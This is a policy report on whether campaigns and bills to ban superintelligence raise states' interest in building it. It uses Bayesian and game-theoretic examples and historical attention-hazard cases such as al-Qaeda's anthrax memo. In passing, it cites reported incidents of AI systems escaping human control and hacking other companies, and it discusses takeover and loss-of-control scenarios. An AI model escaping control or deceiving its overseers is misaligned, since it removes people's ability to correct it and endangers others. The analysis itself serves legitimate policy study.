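# Whether prohibiting superintelligence advertises its strategic value to states

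## The proposed bans and the worry that they advertise

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. No developer has announced such a system, but many of the leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Since October 2025, a campaign to prohibit superintelligence has grown from an open letter into bills before the US Congress and the British Parliament. This report uses "ban call" to mean any public demand, bill or treaty proposal for such a prohibition.

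One objection to ban calls, largely separate from whether a ban would work, is that asking for a worldwide prohibition with long prison terms also tells every defence ministry that the technology could decide wars and make fortunes. Some ministries may conclude that they had better build it first. The ban call would then have had an advertising effect, which is a rise in a state's interest or investment in the technology caused by a ban, a ban call or arms control talks.

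### What the campaigners propose

Most later proposals draw on the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a very short text published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A note above the text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the note, the Statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence.

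The Statement has done well on that measure. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, which organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right.

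The first condition leaves open the possibility that someone will one day build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. An optimistic government may think its own laboratories could bring that day closer.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary from the day of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two alternative definitions of superintelligence: a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill is a little narrower. As Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026),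 a system must exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, whereas matching it was enough in the summary. Both versions set a lower threshold for superintelligence than the Statement does.

The bill couples this permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a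 term the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Abroad, the United States would use agreements, allied coordination and export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

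The British bill comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction risk from superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not refer to human intelligence. A defence ministry official could read it as describing a threat or as specifying a weapon.

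ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban on superintelligence as a first step toward an international agreement. Individuals who develop superintelligence would face up to life imprisonment, and companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The ban would bind the Crown, so the British state could not build superintelligence either. Ministers would have a duty to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year.

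### Bans, pauses and pacing

People often confuse bans, pauses and pacing in public debate. A ban forbids a kind of system, whoever builds it. A pause halts current work for a fixed period or until rules exist. Pacing allows the work to continue but limits its speed. The 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months called for a pause, and the 2025 Statement calls for a ban. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both in a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres.

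A government that hears calls for a six-month halt on anything above GPT-4 learns that people are nervous about current systems. Calls to ban superintelligence draw its attention to a future system, what that system could do to an army or a government, and the fact that some people consider it dangerous enough to forbid outright. If either demand advertises, the ban should do so more. But the ban also carries a stronger warning, so its net effect on a government is harder to predict, and evidence about pause campaigns doesn't necessarily apply to it.

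### The worry and the people who hold it

The bluntest published version of this worry predates the Statement. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) considers what would happen if activists who lobby for regulation and pauses convinced the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. He argues that the government "will drive research and development for military purposes", as it has with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years, rather than regulate AI to a halt. The research would move from companies to the state, most likely to the military, and most likely with the same researchers.

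Some of the ban campaign's language fits this argument well. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes Sanders as saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A government could agree with that and take over the development of superintelligence from the companies.

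Landau-Taylor's main evidence comes from industry, where warnings about superintelligence had drawn entrepreneurs into building it a decade earlier. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event of the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether their awareness campaign might speed up the research it warned against, and both thought this was entirely plausible.

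It is doubtful how far this carries over to states. An entrepreneur needs only one rich backer, while a state programme needs budgets, ministries and a reason that survives a change of government. Landau-Taylor concedes that the early predictions of an arms race were wrong in one respect, because they imagined competition with foreign projects, but American companies competed with each other for profit instead. The essay names no cases from the hundred years of military development. It does show that the worry doesn't depend on anyone being right about superintelligence. Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon, but expects a government that believes it is to spend the money anyway.

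Some people who want AI development paused share the worry. They say that most people who heard the early warnings decided AI was dangerous and best left alone, but a few decided it was powerful and that they should be the ones to build it, and those few started the race. Governments could split in the same way, with far more money and force. Calling for a ban may therefore be an attention hazard, a risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea even when it is already public.

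The two versions make a stronger case together than either does alone. A machine that could disempower humanity would have to be enormously capable, so anyone who warns of the danger is also saying that the machine would be powerful. Even if nine governments are frightened by the warning, a tenth may see an opportunity. If the tenth has the chips and the engineers, and believes it could build and test the system safely in a sealed laboratory, the warning will not deter it. Once it starts, the other nine have a reason to start too.

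### Four links that evidence can test

For a ban call to pull a state into building superintelligence, four things have to happen:

1. Reach: the call gets to the people who decide on state programmes.
2. Belief: it raises their estimate that superintelligence would be decisive in war or wealth.
3. Balance: that rise outweighs whatever the call tells them about danger.
4. Extra effort: money or programmes follow that would not have come anyway.

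The chain fails if any link does. If, purely for illustration, each of the four links has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that a particular government completes the sequence is 0.5^4, or about 6%. But if ten governments were able to build superintelligence and reacted independently, the chance that at least one completed it would be 1 − (1 − 0.0625)^10, or about 48%. The worry can therefore look remote or pressing, depending on whether one considers a particular government or all of them. Ten is probably too many, given what such a programme would cost, and governments that watch one another do not react independently.

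Reach is the easiest link to check because it leaves a paper trail, and there is plenty of evidence that calls for a ban have reached legislators. Sanders's data-centre bill quotes the Statement. Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says the group presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers later asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, and that the government declined. A signatory's case for the ban has also appeared at RUSI, a British defence think tank, where military readers would see it. But legislators and think-tank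 readers do not run weapons programmes. A mention of these calls in a defence ministry's planning papers or a head of government's briefing would show that they had reached the people who do.

To test whether a call for a ban changes a government's belief that superintelligence would be decisive, researchers need to know how strongly the government held that belief before and after the call. A government that was already nearly certain could not become much more convinced. Good evidence would include intelligence assessments from both periods, or officials' later testimony. An experiment could also help if it randomly assigned officials to read either a call for a ban or a neutral text, then compared their answers. Public boasts are poor evidence, since leaders make them for an audience. Some supporters of a treaty think calls for a ban no longer do much to change governments' beliefs, because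 rich companies are already racing openly and governments hardly need telling. Others reply that governments could still pay more attention to superintelligence than they do now.

The effect of calling for a ban depends on whether officials focus on the power of superintelligence or on the difficulty of controlling it, and the British campaign has clearly considered this. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel said that superintelligence would not be "a weapon a country could possess and wield" but a danger to the country that built it. In Parliament he called it a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres that no one commanded. An official who believes that has no reason to want one, however powerful it is. The key factor is perceived controllability, meaning how likely a government thinks it is that it could control a superintelligence it had built. A useful study would measure both this belief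 and the belief that superintelligence would be decisive, then ask participants whether they would fund a programme. It could find that calling for a ban lowers a state's interest.

Extra effort can show up in budgets, new agencies, military contracts and purchases of computing power, but only when compared with what a state would have done anyway. If the finance ministry had provisionally planned a programme a year before the call for a ban, the call did not cause it. It would be suggestive if spending rose faster in states where the call was prominent than in similar states where it was not. A planning document that cites the call as a reason would be much stronger evidence. Failing to find one would prove less, since states classify such documents.

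### Why timing alone does not show cause

Events in September 2026 show how timing can mislead. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. On 22 September, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His remark could look like an advertising effect of the announcement, but it came too early to be an effect of the unveiling. Roll Call reported that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was making a state visit to Washington that week, and Trump had described AI as a race before. Rivalry with China explains the remark at least as well as the bill does.

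A common cause is harder to rule out. The press release announcing the bill cited recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. Those incidents helped prompt the call for a ban, and they also showed defence ministries what such systems can do. If a ministry had raised its AI spending that autumn, it could have been reacting to the incidents rather than to the call for a ban.

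The influence can also run the other way, because campaigners tend to call for bans when they see companies and states begin to race. A call for a ban will then often come just before a surge in state spending that was already coming.

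## Theory: what a state can learn from a call for a ban

A call for a ban can change a state's plans only by changing what the people who make those plans believe. Officials may find the call's arguments convincing. They may also treat the call itself as evidence that superintelligence is feasible, even if they read only the headline, since people seldom campaign to ban technology that would never work.

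Probability theory offers a way to work out how much a sensible government should infer from a call for a ban, and so to examine the belief and balance links in the chain set out earlier. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any government.

### How far the belief should move

Take a government that puts the chance that superintelligence would be decisive at 0.30. That is its prior belief. It then hears a ban call, and asks how likely it was to hear one in each of two worlds. Suppose the chance is 0.6 if superintelligence would be decisive and 0.4 if it would not, because people also campaign against technologies that come to little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

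0.30 × 0.6 / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

Only the ratio of the two chances matters, here 1.5. Chances of 0.06 and 0.04 would have produced the same rise of nine points.

A ban call most affects a government that has not made up its mind about whether superintelligence will be decisive. A government that starts with a probability of 0.90 ends at 0.93, because it had little left to learn. One that starts at 0.05 ends at 0.07, because it thinks superintelligence will probably not be decisive and so expects about 93% of the ban calls it might hear to be false alarms. If p is the prior probability, the rise is 0.5 × p × (1 − p) / (1 + 0.5 × p), which peaks at about ten percentage points when p is near 0.45 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

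It is hard to say which governments those are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would put them near 0.05. But they also cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The estimates of that commission's members must already have been too high to rise much further.

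Repeated calls could shift a sceptic's view further. Five independent calls, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise a probability of 0.05 to 0.29. Real calls are far from independent, since most of the later proposals draw on the same Statement and many signatories have read the same few books. An official who treated the 71,390 signatures as independent pieces of evidence would be making a mistake, though perhaps a common one.

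The belief that advanced AI would give a country a decisive strategic advantage can matter even if it is wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that it would, because the country would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. But they expect foreign governments to take the possibility seriously as AI improves, and some might take extreme action to prevent it.

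### Whether anyone could control it

The next step is to add perceived controllability. Call it c, and let V stand for the gain from a decisive system that the government controls, and L for the loss from one that escapes. The value of building is then

p × [c × V − (1 − c) × L]

with nothing gained or lost if superintelligence turns out not to be decisive. Set V and L both at 100. With p at 0.30 and c at 0.8, building is worth 0.30 × (80 − 20) = 18. If a programme costs 20, the government does not start one.

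The call for a ban then raises p to 0.39. If the government learns only that superintelligence is powerful, c stays at 0.8, the value rises to 23.5 and the programme goes ahead. If the call also persuades the government that the system would be hard to control, and c falls to 0.6, the value drops to 7.8 and there is no programme. The two effects cancel when c falls to about 0.73, which is a fairly modest loss of confidence in the engineers.

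When V and L are equal, the bracket is negative for any c below 0.5, and further evidence that superintelligence would be decisive makes building look worse. More generally, the break-even point is L / (V + L). For a government that thinks losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good, it is 0.8.

### A rival who builds anyway

Governments also ask what happens if they hold back and somebody else does not. Suppose a rival will build superintelligence regardless with probability r, and that a disaster in the rival's laboratory would be as bad for everyone as one at home. A government that holds back then escapes the disaster only with probability 1 − r, so only that share of the loss counts against building:

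p × [c × V − (1 − c) × (1 − r) × L]

| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Before the call | After the call, c still 0.8 | After the call, c down to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 23.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 27.4 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 24 | 31.3 | 23.5 |

If the rival is certain to build, a warning that cuts c from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the value of building only from 24 to 23.5, so the government still builds even though it is much more frightened.

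With a programme cost of 20, building is worthwhile before the call if r is above a third. After a call that lowers c to 0.6, it is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.78. A government whose estimate of r lies between those figures would have built without the warning but does not build after hearing it. Above 0.78, the government builds either way. A call can lead a government to start a new programme only if r is below a third and confidence in control holds up, so the government must have been fairly relaxed about its rivals and very sure of its engineers. Governments with r above a third would already be building, although a rise in p might still lead them to spend more.

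The formula is crude and probably understates the pressure to build, because it leaves out the harm of standing aside while a rival succeeds and keeps control, which is the main worry for many defence ministries. It also holds r fixed, although a worldwide ban is meant to lower r. If a call led a government to cut its estimate of r from 1 to 0.5 and its c to 0.6, the value would fall from 24 to 15.7 and the government would stop its programme. News that the others might stop does more to dissuade a government that believes its rivals are racing than any warning about danger.

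### Who is calling

The ratio of 1.5 should vary with who makes the call. Activists have no secret test results, and a government may believe they would object to any powerful technology. In that case, their call is about as likely whether or not superintelligence would be decisive, so the ratio is close to 1 and the government learns almost nothing from the call itself. The activists' arguments about control can still persuade officials, because officials can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

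A rival state's call for a ban can reveal more, and what it reveals depends on the state's position in the race. The same starting beliefs as before divide into a 70% chance that superintelligence is not decisive, a 24% chance that it is decisive and controllable, and a 6% chance that it is decisive and uncontrollable. A state that leads the race and expects to control the result would be foolish to ask for a ban, so suppose the leader's call is ten times as likely in the uncontrollable case as in either of the others. After such a call, p, the probability that superintelligence is decisive, rises from 0.30 to 0.55. But c, the probability that it is controllable if decisive, falls from 0.80 to 0.29, and the value of building falls from 18 to about −23.

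A trailing state wants to freeze the race whenever it fears losing. Suppose it is twice as likely to call for a ban if superintelligence is decisive, whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. Then p rises to 0.46, c stays at 0.8 and building is worth about 28. The listener has learned that a competitor takes superintelligence's strategic value seriously, but nothing about the danger. In this example, the advertising effect is strongest when the state that wants the ban is losing.

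These results assume that the listener believes the speaker. But a leading state could call for a ban hoping that others will stop while it continues in secret. Patell and Guest examine the related problem of how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise gives a government something to lose, because voters and foreign partners may punish it for breaking its word. But they point out that an aggressive government could pretend to show restraint until it had the advantage and then break its promise, since the gains might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. It is unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for deceiving an adversary to America's benefit. Even an honest promise may not outlast the officials who made it. The same doubts apply to a promise not to build superintelligence.

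A state that takes the call for a ruse concludes that its rival wants superintelligence, is confident of controlling it and intends to build it. The bottom row of the table then applies, with c still at 0.8, and building is worth 31.3, the highest figure there. A call is harder to dismiss if the speaker has given something up to make it. A leading state that closed a large project and let inspectors in before asking others to stop would have given up part of its lead, which a bluffing state would be reluctant to do.

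A state may also misjudge who is calling for a ban. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way might take an American activist's or company's call for a ban as the US government's position, especially if the official already suspects, as some in China do, that calls to slow down are meant to contain China.

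Commercial motives also make the signal harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They are writing about talk of a race, not calls for a ban. A company that asked for its own product to be outlawed would be more credible, but one that only describes its product as dangerously powerful may just be promoting it.

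### What race models say about information

Several formal models examine how information affects a race to build a dangerous technology, and people sometimes cite them as proof that talking about AI is risky. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the care it took. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

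Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows anyone's skill, each team knows only its own, and everybody knows everybody's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and skill anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows its own skill, and about 42% when all skills are public. Teams that discover they are close in skill skimp on safety to get ahead. They call this the curse of too much information and class it as an information hazard. When enmity is lower and skill matters little, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

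*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a state that is ahead will probably win but may not, and "decisiveness" is how much a lead improves the chance of winning. Elsewhere in this report, the word describes the prize rather than the contest. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner raises the chance of winning by more. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the paper's main example. Below that, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the added danger from states that learn they are close.

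In both models, the information is about how capable the competitors are. A call for a ban contains almost none of that. It gives information about the prize and its dangers instead, so the finding that too much information is harmful does not apply. The closest factor in the models is enmity, which is how much a competitor minds losing to another. A government that comes to believe superintelligence is decisive will mind losing more, and both models imply that it will then take less care. Neither model can show whether the call draws a new state into the race, because every competitor is already in it.

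Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss historical races, one of which is closer to the question. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the boast helped push the United States to speed up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. But the Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, so the Americans were reacting to more than the boast.

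Their account of the atomic bomb suggests that governments are most persuaded by evidence that a weapon will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough to forecast a completion date. Once officials knew the bomb would work, American spending climbed, reaching 0.4% of national income by 1944. A call for a ban contains no evidence comparable to a measurement of critical mass. Building AGI would be far more instructive, as the blogger Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*: a country that built it first and showed it off would prove to everyone else that it could be done, and set them racing too.

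*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful model here because it lets states stay out. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause, which is safe but slow. The choice depends most on how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely. The thresholds in the paper's appendix imply that, for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, pausing is the better response to a rival that pauses once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival races, losing control would have to be about 8.9 times as bad. If the winner's advantage is smaller, at 0.7 on a scale where 1 means winner-takes-all, the threshold for pausing when the rival pauses falls to about 0.8.

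A call for a ban raises both the perceived cost of losing control, which favours a pause, and the perceived advantage of winning, which favours a race. Roussel and colleagues also find that certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, so a call that made it sound inevitable would add to the incentive to race. They believe expert warnings since 2023 have on balance raised the perceived cost. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. The paper's model treats the cost as an objective fact that both states share, and differing beliefs are left to future work. However, the worry that a ban advertises superintelligence's value is mostly about governments drawing different conclusions from the same words.

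The trailing state is harder to persuade in this game. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, it prefers to pause as long as the other side does too, no matter how much harm losing control would do. The trailing state still prefers to race unless that harm is about 3.6 times the value of winning, because racing recklessly is its only real chance to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which the trailing state is more cautious. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. The models therefore leave open whether a call for a ban would tempt a trailing state, and how hostile that state feels probably matters more than the wording of the call.

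### Arguing for restraint from a decisive prize

Two prominent arguments against racing to build superintelligence start from the premise that it would be strategically decisive. If that premise makes more states want to build it, the arguments may help cause the race they are meant to prevent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who favor one. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. On these assumptions, the paper argues, a race is dangerous at every stage. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy may attack the project before it is finished. If the project survives, its makers may lose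 control of the system. The first assumption makes that loss worse, because the system could overwhelm armies, and more likely, because only very fast progress would let one country get so far ahead before others caught up. If its makers do keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end American democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore does best by matching what the other does. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is better than one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

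The paper also contains an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government cares only about national survival, and regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% one. A warning that raised its estimate of the risk of losing control from 10% to 25% would persuade it not to build. But if the warning also raised its estimate of the chance that China would build one to 30%, it would still build.

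Whether the premise undercuts the argument depends on the audience. A government that already believes superintelligence is decisive learns a good deal about its dangers and nothing new about its power. Katzke and Futerman say that a state unaware of the advantage would have no motive to race. The paper gives such a state that motive, along with reasons to resist it. If the state accepts the whole argument, it should hold back, because the link between a decisive lead and loss of control lowers c as p rises. But a reader who stops after the first assumption learns only the motive to race.

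The case for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on the leading states sharing an awareness of superintelligence's strategic value, and they are unlikely to all become aware of it at the same time. A state that understood this value before its rivals did could build superintelligence without much fear of attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would then have no reason to race, since nobody else would be racing. That holds for a state that wants only security, but one that wanted dominance for its own sake would see an opportunity to gain it.

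*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, advises President Trump to take a strong stand against any attempt to develop superintelligence, at home or abroad, as a way to bring China to the negotiating table. That would be a call for a ban from a leading state, the kind of speaker whose call should lower c most, as long as China believed it.

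In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share the premise but have less faith in agreement. They say a country that alone possessed superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that states are strongly drawn to AI research done entirely by AI systems because it could lead to that monopoly. They reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because nobody could verify it and partly because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. On that view, a treaty's list of forbidden capabilities would interest a defence ministry as a guide to what to develop.

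Their alternative is deterrence. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the terms used above, the threat makes building less attractive even if states value the prize as highly as before. A programme worth 23.5 is worth about 11.7 if rivals have an even chance of wrecking it, well below its cost of 20. Advertising the value of superintelligence even helps deterrence, up to a point, because the more decisive superintelligence looks, the more determined rivals will be to stop one another from getting it.

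The scheme therefore depends on how credible governments find the threat. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. A government that accepted the premise but doubted the threat would be keener to build after reading *Superintelligence Strategy*. It would also find practical advice there, because the paper recommends AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories to stay competitive.

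Hendrycks and colleagues say that without coordination, whether states let AI take over its own development will also depend on how likely they think they are to lose control. They fear officials would accept a risk above 10% rather than fall behind a rival. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the first atomic test.

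Campaigners could warn about superintelligence without advertising its strategic value by questioning how much advantage it would give a state. Rendall and colleagues list relevant doubts: countermeasures might protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and espionage might erase any lead before its owner could use it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. But the argument for a ban also depends on superintelligence being powerful. An official persuaded that it could not defeat a nuclear power may wonder how it could disempower humanity, and whether a ban is needed.

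## Attention hazards in biosecurity and AI safety

In the previous section's worked examples, the government already had some estimate of how likely superintelligence was to be decisive. Many governments may never have made one. A call for a ban could affect them just by prompting someone to look into the subject. The best-documented case of a warning having this effect comes from biological weapons.

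### How a public idea becomes more dangerous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of spreading it, when the information may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He distinguishes six ways information can pass from one person to another. The right-hand column below applies them to calls for a ban, which he does not discuss.

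| Type of hazard | What creates the risk | What a call for a ban could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon | Very little, unless a bill lists forbidden techniques |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The idea of superintelligence, to an official who has never come across it |
| Attention | Pointing at a potent idea that is already known | A reason to study superintelligence before other technologies |
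| Template | An example that others imitate, such as a bad role model | Little |
| Signalling | What an act reveals about the person who does it | The caller's fear of losing a race |
| Evocation | A vivid way of presenting something | Images of machines that defeat armies |

An attention hazard can involve data as well as ideas. Bostrom also groups hazards by the harm they do. If a call for a ban led a hostile state to start a programme, it would be an attention hazard and, in the grouping by harm, an "enemy hazard", because the information would have made an opponent stronger.

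Attention hazards arise because there are many ways to do harm, and it takes effort for an adversary to work out which are worth pursuing. If a country's experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives. The better the experts are at identifying their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their published conclusions are to its enemies.

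A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a defence ministry has 40 technologies it might study and enough staff to study four a year. If it chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of studying superintelligence this year. If a study has an even chance of leading to a programme, the chance of a programme is 5%. A prominent call for a ban that makes the ministry certain to do the study raises that figure to 50%, without changing the technology or what the study would find. Once the ministry has done its study, further calls add nothing by this route, and the study may well conclude that building superintelligence would be a mistake.

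Bostrom's definition covers only true information. If superintelligence gave no strategic advantage, a call for prohibition that persuaded a government that it did would not count as an information hazard, though it could start the same programme. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are. He suspects that research into catastrophic risks reduces those risks on balance, although he admits that this is partly what one would like to believe.

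### The al-Qaeda memo

In 2001 a reporter for the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul. According to the seller, thieves had taken them from the office of Muhammad Atef, who headed al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message to Atef dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading a Western book on biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces much of the message. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by saying again and again how worrying it was that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to obtain.

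This closely matches the definition of an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri knew the idea was old. He noted that the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, and he attached a reading list of published books and journal articles. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. The following month he and Atef started a chemical and biological weapons programme, code-named Yogurt, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

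In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009), a specialist in biological arms control, blames American officials and experts for overheated discussion of bioterrorism that he argues "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's bioweapons effort. If terrorists carry out a successful biological attack, he thinks much of the blame will lie with people who kept explaining how useful such weapons would be to terrorists. He withholds his reference to a published scientific paper on anthrax so as not to direct would-be attackers to it.

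One warning may have reached al-Qaeda. In November 1997 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have had Cohen in mind, and mentions an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag turned up in Afghanistan.

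"Provoked" is still too strong a word, because al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction well before 1999. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes a long-standing ambition and reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons from the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* points to bin Laden's wish for a deterrent against American weapons as another motive.

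These accounts explain why al-Qaeda wanted a weapon of mass destruction, and the memo explains why it looked at biological ones. The warnings seem to have steered a search that was already under way. There is also some doubt about Cohen's part in it, because Leitenberg dates the start of the biological effort to 1997. If it began before November that year, the broadcast cannot have started it.

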